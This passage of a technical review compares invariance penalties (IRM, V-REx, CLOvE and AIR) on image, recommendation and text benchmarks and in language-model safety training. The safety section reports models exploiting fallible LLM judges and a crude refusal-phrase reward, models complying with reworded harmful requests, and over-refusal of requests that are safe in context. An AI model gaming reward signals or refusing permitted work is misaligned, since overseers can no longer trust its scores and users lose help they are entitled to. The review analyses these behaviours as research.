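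CLOvE's success depended on which feature was stable. When the digit agreed with the label 95% of the time and the color was spurious, the network misread digits at about the same rate as the 5% label noise. Wald and colleagues report that this made the exact invariant classifier hard to find. CLOvE also used mini-batches of 512 examples per environment for about 5,000 steps, whereas the other methods used all the data at every step for 500 steps.

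### Ties on photographs

On collections of ordinary images, the three methods that have been through DomainBed are hard to tell apart. VLCS combines photographs from four older collections, and OfficeHome contains everyday objects in four styles. Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx under the first selection rule and copied the ERM and IRM figures from the DomainBed paper:

| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
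|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4% ± 0.3 | 85.7% ± 0.5 | 67.5% ± 0.5 |
| IRM | 78.1% ± 0.0 | 84.4% ± 1.1 | 66.6% ± 1.0 |
| V-REx | 77.9% ± 0.5 | 85.8% ± 0.6 | 66.7% ± 0.5 |

The penalized methods score between 1.3 points below ERM and 0.7 points above it. V-REx does slightly better than ERM on two collections and slightly worse on the third.

A defender of the penalties can reply that the theory predicts these ties. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every DomainBed collection except Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how they map to labels. For example, a photograph and a sketch of a dog are both labelled "dog". Under that kind of shift, a flexible network trained with ERM has little to gain from invariance.

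Yoshida and Naganuma found a matching pattern. On PACS, VLCS and Rotated MNIST (where environments differ in the angle of the digits), higher accuracy in the training environments went with higher accuracy in the test environment for every method they tried. On Colored MNIST, higher training accuracy went with lower test accuracy. Selecting models by training-environment accuracy is therefore reasonable on the first three datasets, but on Colored MNIST it favors models that do worse in the test environment.

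This reply defends the theory but makes it less useful, because a practitioner has little reason to add a penalty if most natural collections behave like PACS. Also, one DomainBed collection, Terra Incognita, resembles the example of cows and camels fairly closely. It contains photographs of wild animals from fixed cameras at four locations, so each location has its own background and probably its own mix of species. IRM scored 47.9% ± 0.7 there and ERM scored 47.2% ± 0.4. With the oracle rule, IRM scored lower than ERM, at 50.9% against 52.7%.

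Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that substantial gains over ERM were hard to get on these collections, but they do not claim that the methods can never improve on it. Each method assumes a different kind of invariance, and no one can test that assumption in advance.

### CLOvE on WILDS

The largest reported gains for any of the three penalties date from 2021, when Wald and colleagues tested CLOvE on WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in real applications. They used three of its classification tasks:

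- **FMoW:** assign satellite images to 62 types of building or land use. The test images come from later years, and the score is the accuracy in the worst region of the world.
- **Camelyon17:** detect tumor tissue in microscope images from a hospital that supplied no training data.
- **CivilComments:** detect toxic online comments. The score is the average accuracy over groups of comments, with groups defined by the identities that a comment mentions.

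The accuracies below are for models first trained with ERM. The two corrections are ordinary isotonic regression on pooled validation data and its robust version.

| Task | ERM | Pooled correction | Robust correction | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

The gains of 9 to 17 points are far larger than any in DomainBed, but they don't come from a direct comparison of training with CLOvE and training with ERM. Wald and colleagues first trained each model on the training set in the usual way, then fed its internal features into a new network with three hidden layers and trained that network with CLOvE on the labeled validation set. The results in the CLOvE column therefore reflect more labeled data and a second round of training. On Camelyon17, the validation set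 adds 60,000 images to the 336,000 in the training set.

The comparison doesn't include a run that trains the same small network on the same validation data with $\lambda = 0$, which would isolate the effect of the penalty. The pooled correction is a partial substitute because it uses the same extra labels but never compares environments. It accounts for 13.3 of the 16.7 points gained on CivilComments and half of the gain on Camelyon17, so much of the improvement on those two tasks doesn't require invariance.

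The FMoW result is the most interesting of the three because the pooled correction brings only half a point out of 11.5. The robust correction, which compares environments, adds another 4 points. But adjusting a network's finished predictions is a poor substitute for retraining it, especially with 62 classes. FMoW also has two validation sets, one from the training years and one from 2013–2016, between the training and test periods. If the second stage used the later set, it would also have benefited from more recent data.

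CLOvE's 9-point gain over ERM on Camelyon17 could also be due to chance. Over four runs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 14.4 points for ERM and 4.9 for CLOvE. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the gain is about 7.6 points. The gain on FMoW has a standard error of about 1.2 points and is not in doubt.

The data splits differ from the standard ones too. CLOvE needs several environments in its fine-tuning data, but the usual version of Camelyon17 trains on three hospitals and validates on a fourth. Wald and colleagues instead used all four for both training and validation, and kept the fifth for testing. This change applies to every column of the table, so it does not favor CLOvE within the study, but the numbers are not comparable with other published WILDS results.

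The study also ran IRM with the benchmark's default settings and no hyperparameter search. IRM scored 31.3% on FMoW, 70.9% on Camelyon17 and 40.6% on CivilComments, where its standard deviation was 16 points. Fine-tuning the IRM models with CLOvE raised all three scores, but fine-tuning ERM models with CLOvE gave higher final accuracy on all three tasks. On this evidence, applying a penalty only during fine-tuning works better than applying one in both stages.

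### How evenly the errors are spread

Accuracy doesn't always reflect what the penalties change, as the false solution of the two-bit problem showed. Yoshida and Naganuma therefore compared variants of IRM by how much their expected calibration error (ECE) varies across environments.

Besides ERM and IRMv1, they tested four variants. Information-bottleneck IRM (IB-IRM) adds a second penalty to IRMv1, on the spread of the model's extracted features:

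$$\lambda \left\| \nabla_w R_e(w \cdot f)\big|_{w=1} \right\|^2 + \gamma \operatorname{Var}(f).$$

The idea is that a model allowed only limited variation will drop whatever it does not need, including spurious features. Bayesian IRM (BIRM) averages the IRMv1 penalty over random perturbations of the parameters. IRM Game uses one classifier per environment, and PAIR balances the ordinary loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty.

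With ECE in percentage points, the results on three image collections were:

| Method | Mean test accuracy | Mean test ECE | ECE variance, Rotated MNIST | ECE variance, PACS | ECE variance, VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4% | 10.2 | 2.2 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| IRMv1 | 78.1% | 13.8 | 3.6 | 23.6 | 66.0 |
| IB-IRM | 76.8% | 7.5 | 0.2 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| BIRM | 75.0% | 11.0 | 1.9 | 45.8 | 12.8 |
| IRM Game | 76.7% | 9.2 | 4.4 | 16.7 | 6.5 |
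| PAIR | 75.5% | 11.5 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 33.5 |

The accuracies are weak evidence of which method is better, because Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training at a threshold they chose to make the accuracies similar.

They conclude that IB-IRM is the most consistent. Averaged over the three collections, its ECE variance is 9.4, against 13.3 for ERM. IRM Game is slightly lower at 9.2, but IB-IRM is best on log loss and on a version of ECE with equally filled bins. IRMv1 is designed to make the output fit every environment, yet its calibration varied more than ERM's on all three collections. On VLCS, its ECE at test time was 22.8 points, against 12.6 for ERM.

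IB-IRM's advantage may come from lower confidence overall rather than from invariance. If a model's ECE is 4 points in one environment and 16 in another, the variance is 36. Halving both errors reduces the variance to 9, although one environment is still four times as badly calibrated as the other. Yoshida and Naganuma suggest that IB-IRM is better calibrated because restricting the spread of the features makes a network less confident. The results fit this explanation. IB-IRM has a much lower test ECE than ERM on Rotated MNIST and VLCS, where its variance is also much lower. On PACS, its test ECE is almost as high as ERM's (12.0 against 13.1), and its variance is slightly higher than ERM's. Comparing IB-IRM with ERM plus an ordinary correction for overconfidence would help test this explanation.

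The results on Colored MNIST are more favorable to the penalties. IRMv1, IB-IRM, BIRM and PAIR were about equally well calibrated in the training and test environments, while ERM was far worse at test time. Raising $\lambda$ or $\gamma$ lowered the test ECE further. But Yoshida and Naganuma chose the settings for this dataset by test accuracy, because they saw no other way to deal with the trade-off between the training and test environments.

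### Comparisons from 2026

None of these studies trains with IRMv1, V-REx and CLOvE under one protocol. Wald and colleagues did not test V-REx, DomainBed does not include CLOvE, and Yoshida and Naganuma tested V-REx only as one ingredient of PAIR. The 2026 comparisons do not cover all three under one protocol either, but they add evidence on individual pairs of methods.

The main image experiment, by Wang, He and Cui, used digits with a bright marker. In it, IRMv1 damaged recognition of the digits sooner than V-REx did.

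A second comparison comes from online shopping, where *RMBRec* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) predicts purchases from several kinds of behavior, such as viewing an item or putting it in the cart. It treats each behavior as an environment and penalizes the variance of the losses across behaviors, which is the V-REx penalty. A separate term pulls each user's representation for the other behaviors toward the one for purchases. The paper reports that the variance penalty consistently did better than two gradient-based versions of IRM in the same model.

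They also removed the variance penalty and kept everything else. The score is the share of users whose held-out purchase appears among the model's top ten recommendations:

| Data set | With variance penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Taobao | 14.6% | 13.2% |
| TMall | 15.5% | 13.6% |
| Beibei | 9.2% | 8.7% |

This is a clear gain over training without the penalty, on real data and averaged over five runs. It does not refute the sceptics, because the test contains no new environment. The held-out purchases come from the same users and the same kind of behavior as the training purchases. The table supports the narrower claim that balancing the losses helps when some training signals are noisy.

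V-REx is also limited because it cannot separate noise in an environment from a poor fit. In the TMall data, only 0.12% of purchases have a matching cart record, so the cart behavior is almost pure noise for this task. Leaving it out was a better remedy than the penalty. When Cai and colleagues did so, the score rose from 15.5% to 19.0%, a larger change than the penalty produced on any data set.

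The third comparison, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), uses medical and other text to study what happens when the link between a document's source and its label changes after training. Suppose a model has to find mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites, and one site originally selected notes in which such mentions were common. The model can learn to recognize that site's style and predict "yes". Once the site sends ordinary notes, the model predicts "yes" too often.

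Tan and colleagues built a toolkit that extends DomainBed to text and creates shifts in the correlation between source and label at any chosen strength. It includes nineteen methods, among them ERM and IRM but not V-REx or CLOvE. They find that ERM is vulnerable to these shifts and that oracle selection also fails. Removing the correlation from the training data, for instance by resampling, remains a strong baseline.

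The problem also calls for a different kind of invariance. Tan and colleagues want the prediction to be independent of the source once the label is known, whereas IRM and calibration penalties require the label to be independent of the source once the prediction is known. These requirements conflict when the label is more common in one source than in another. A model that flags 80% of the notes with a mention and 20% of those without one, at both sites, meets the first requirement. But if half of the notes at one site contain a mention and a fifth of those at the other, 80% of the flagged notes are correct at the first site and only 50% at the second. The model is then not invariant by the standard of IRM or CLOvE, although its error rates are the same at both sites.

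## The variance penalty in language-model safety training

A language model may refuse a harmful request in plain wording but comply when the same request is reworded or reformatted. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, treat this as a failure of invariance. Each wording or format is an environment, and its risk is the negative of the average reward for the model's answers. If refusals depend on the wording, the risks will usually differ across environments, and V-REx penalizes their variance.

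However, some of these rewards are more reliable than others. A program can check a multiple-choice or true/false answer against a key. An open-ended answer has no key, so another language model has to judge it, and training can produce unsafe answers that the judge scores highly. Models also tend to score higher on the checkable formats. V-REx does not account for which risk is measured more reliably.

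### Closing the gap from the wrong side

Let $R_a$ be the risk in the reliable format and $R_o$ the risk in an open-ended one. With two environments, the V-REx objective is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(R_a + R_o) + \tfrac{\lambda}{4}(R_a - R_o)^2.$$

Suppose that correct behavior earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The model behaves correctly 90% of the time in the reliable format and 50% of the time in the open-ended one, so the risks are −0.9 and −0.5. With $\lambda = 10$, the objective compares three outcomes as follows:

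| Outcome | $R_a$ | $R_o$ | Average risk | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.70 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Open-ended answers improve | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Reliable format gets worse | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.55 | 0.025 | −0.525 |

Improving the open-ended answers is best. But if the model cannot easily do that, it can still lower the objective by getting worse at the format it had nearly mastered, dropping from 90% to 60%.

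This happens because V-REx can give the better environment a negative weight, here −1.5. It does so whenever $\lambda$ exceeds $1/(R_o - R_a) = 2.5$. Wang, Yao and colleagues prove that above this threshold, some change to the model lowers the objective and worsens performance on the reliable format, while leaving performance on the open-ended format unchanged to first order. The proof assumes that the two gradients do not lie along the same line, and it does not show that training will make that change.

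In Colored MNIST, the same pressure was useful because the model's lower risk in the better environment came from relying on color. In safety training, the reliable format may have a lower risk only because its questions are easier and its scoring is more accurate, and making the model worse on that format would then gain nothing.

### Anchor Invariance Regularization

The remedy of Wang, Yao and colleagues, *Anchor Invariance Regularization* (AIR), calls the reliable format the anchor and pulls only the other formats toward it:

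$$\Omega_{AIR} = \sum_{c \ne a} \big(R_c - \operatorname{sg}[R_a]\big)^2.$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, leaves the value of $R_a$ unchanged but makes training treat it as a constant. The gradient of each term is then $2(R_c - R_a)\nabla R_c$, so the penalty adds no gradient from the reliable format's risk. In the example, adding $10\,\Omega_{AIR}$ to the average risk gives the reliable format a weight of 0.5, the same as without a penalty, and the open-ended format a weight of 8.5.

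The weight on the open-ended format becomes negative when its score is well above the reliable format's. If the judge's average reward rises to 0.98 while the reliable format stays at 0.90, the weight is $0.5 + 20 \times (-0.08) = -1.1$, so training pushes the open-ended score back down. The rationale is that a model which fails 10% of the checkable questions has probably not mastered the open-ended ones, and the excess reflects errors by the judge. But AIR does not distinguish an inflated score from a deserved one, so it makes high-scoring answers less likely in either case.

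### The experiments

Wang, Yao and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-14B on a mix of safety requests, moral dilemmas and grade-school mathematics. They wrote each item in several versions, some checkable and some open-ended. During training, a frozen copy of Qwen judged the open-ended safety and moral answers, while a program checked the mathematics. For the final evaluation they used a stronger judge, GPT-4.1.

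They added V-REx and AIR separately to two reinforcement-learning methods. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above that prompt's average. GSPO is a variant that works with the probabilities of whole answers. The main measure is group accuracy, the share of items that a model gets right in every version. With GRPO, the results were:

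| Test | GRPO alone | With V-REx | With AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, familiar kinds of prompt | 71.2% | 35.4% | 84.6% |
| Moral reasoning, familiar | 34.3% | 7.2% | 59.9% |
| Mathematics, familiar | 64.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Safety, new kinds of prompt | 13.7% | 8.8% | 60.8% |
| Moral reasoning, new | 14.7% | 3.7% | 47.8% |
| Mathematics, new | 40.7% | 42.5% | 61.1% |

The paper's headline gains of 12.71% and 33.49% are absolute differences in percentage points between AIR and plain GRPO. Averaged over the three subjects, group accuracy rose from 56.69% to 69.40% on familiar kinds of prompt and from 23.05% to 56.54% on new ones, which are relative gains of 22% and 145%. With GSPO, the absolute gains were 18.7 and 24.6 points, although accuracy on new mathematics prompts fell from 54.9% to 51.3%.

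V-REx did worse than no penalty in five of the six tests, with by far the largest loss on familiar safety and moral prompts. Wang, Yao and colleagues say the loss in mathematics was small because a program can check most of those answers, so the versions differ little in reliability. The small loss fits their account, but they do not report accuracy on the reliable formats separately, so it is unclear whether V-REx made those worse.

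The paper also does not give the $\lambda$ used for V-REx, though it gives 0.0008 for AIR. If V-REx used the same value, the theorem would require a gap of 1,250 between the risks, but the rewards span less than six points. Either V-REx had a much larger $\lambda$, or the theorem describes the training poorly, perhaps because GRPO rescales rewards. A fair comparison would tune $\lambda$ separately for each penalty.

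The V-REx safety figure for familiar prompts, 35.4%, is also odd because it would be 36.8 groups out of 104, while every other safety figure in that part of the paper's results corresponds to a whole number of groups. The V-REx figures for familiar prompts may come from a different evaluation. The figures for new prompts do not have this problem, and AIR's advantage there is very large.

In another test, a crude rule replaced the judge and gave full reward to any open-ended answer containing a stock refusal phrase. The model trained with plain GRPO learned to earn this reward but did badly under a strict judge. The model trained with AIR also maximized the crude reward but kept much better safety behavior, so the penalty did not work simply by holding down the inflated score.

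### What the reliable format has to provide

AIR compares average scores, so a score must mean the same thing in the open-ended and multiple-choice formats. In the experiments, an open-ended refusal earned 1.25 points for being safe and 2.5 if it was also constructive, for instance by suggesting a legal alternative. A multiple-choice answer can't be constructive in this sense, so equal scores in the two formats need not mean equally safe behavior.

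The reliable format also has to be a suitable target. If a model does badly on multiple-choice questions for reasons unrelated to safety, AIR will hold the scores of good open-ended answers down to that level. If the model does well on them, AIR puts more weight on the judge's reward until the open-ended score catches up. This can strengthen the incentive to exploit the judge, because AIR counteracts that incentive only once the open-ended score exceeds the reliable one.

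The stop-gradient does not fully protect the reliable format either. Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the format's performance can still change, because all formats share the same parameters.

The method assumes that the right response is the same in every version of a request, so someone has to decide before training which differences between versions are superficial. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) object in *CASE-Bench* that safety tests often judge a query without its context, which can lead models to refuse requests that are safe in context. The safety items in the AIR experiments came from a collection of harmful requests, so the results do not show whether the model also began to refuse harmless ones.

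### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

Some related methods penalize differences between predictions instead of differences between risks. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies models that watch a robot and score its progress on a written instruction. Paraphrasing the instruction can change the score. Adding a penalty on the variance of the scores across paraphrases made a 4-billion-parameter model more consistent and more accurate. Requiring equal scores is stricter than V-REx's condition of equal risks, which allows errors of equal size in opposite directions. The stricter condition suits this task because a paraphrase does not change the robot's actual progress.

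Even so, a model can easily learn to score paraphrases consistently in a way that isn't useful. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) generated paraphrases of answers and trained guard models, which check whether another model's answers are safe, to give every paraphrase of an answer the same score. When the target was the average of the guard's own scores, its verdicts rarely changed between paraphrases, but it drifted toward calling everything safe. Its accuracy on a separate safety benchmark fell by about 1% of its original value.

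They solved this with a target that depends on how the scores are distributed. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target moves toward the less safe majority. With this target, accuracy rose by 2% to 3% on average, and the guards still changed their verdicts much less often than before training. Like AIR, this method improves on simple averaging by choosing which scores to trust. Training for consistency also reduced the expected calibration error by up to 40%, although calibration was not part of the objective.

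*Consistency training* applies the same idea to a model's answers and needs no reward. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to behave the same with and without irrelevant additions to a prompt, which made the model less susceptible to them. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) later compared four such methods on two smaller models. In that comparison, the additions were hints about the answer to a multiple-choice question, such as a user's stated belief.

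All four methods reduced the influence of wrong hints, but they reduced the influence of correct hints by about as much, so the models had not learned to judge whether a hint was right. They had learned to ignore hints in the place where training always put them, before the question. When the hint came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the model's tendency to follow wrong hints.

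### Variance across reward criteria

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, apply a variance penalty to the different criteria for one answer, such as accuracy and completeness. With ordinary averaging, a high score on one criterion can make up for a failure on another. Their simplest version subtracts $\beta$ times the variance of the standardized scores $Z_1, \ldots, Z_M$ from their mean $\mu$. The effect of raising one score is then

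$$\frac{1}{M}\left[1 - 2\beta(Z_j - \mu)\right].$$

At $\beta = 1$, any score more than 0.5 above the mean has a negative weight, so raising it lowers the total. V-REx has the same flaw, since its penalty can push performance down in the better environment. The preferred version replaces the mean and variance with a soft minimum, which gives low scores more weight but never gives any score a negative weight.

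The settings were chosen on a 7-billion-parameter model, where the explicit variance penalty and the soft minimum did about equally well on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. With the same settings on a 3-billion-parameter model, the variance penalty scored 0.023 at the end of training and the soft minimum 0.154. At 14 billion parameters, the variance penalty scored 0.153 and the soft minimum 0.217, compared with 0.042 for averaging. Both the soft minimum and V-REx are vulnerable to noise, because a criterion can score low when the judge is noisy as well as when the answer is bad.

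### Gradient and calibration penalties in language models

The IRMv1 penalty has had mixed success with text. Grunenwald and colleagues tested it on short biographies in which gender was strongly associated with profession in training and the association was reversed at test time. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRMv1. In nine further tests with artificial shortcuts, IRMv1 gained 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points when the shortcut reversed and lost 2.2 to 11.7 points when it did not. These experiments trained only a linear classifier on a frozen language model, so they don't show how the penalty behaves when the whole model is trained.

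In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the IRMv1 penalty for *unlearning*, which removes hazardous knowledge from a trained model. Later training on unrelated tasks often brings the knowledge back. They treated such tasks as environments and measured forgetting as one minus accuracy on questions about the hazardous material. With a standard unlearning method, forgetting averaged 0.42 during later training on six tasks, close to the 0.37 of a model that had never unlearned anything. Adding the penalty raised average forgetting to 0.65.

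This is a large gain, but invariance probably does not explain it. The penalty worked just as well with one environment, a set of mathematics problems, as with three. With one environment there is nothing to compare, so the penalty only tests whether rescaling the model's outputs would reduce its loss on those problems. Later training can change the model in many ways besides rescaling its outputs.

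Most work on calibration in language models takes other forms. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes models to repair calibration after alignment training, and argues that a model can be perfectly calibrated only at some levels of accuracy. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) corrects confidence scores after training, within groups defined by the topic of a question and the model's written reasoning. Among computer-security questions with similar confidence scores, the scores were too high for some kinds of reasoning and too low for others. A correction by topic alone would miss these errors because they cancel out. CLOvE penalizes this kind of cancellation during training, whereas this method leaves the language model unchanged and needs labeled examples from the domain where people will use the model.
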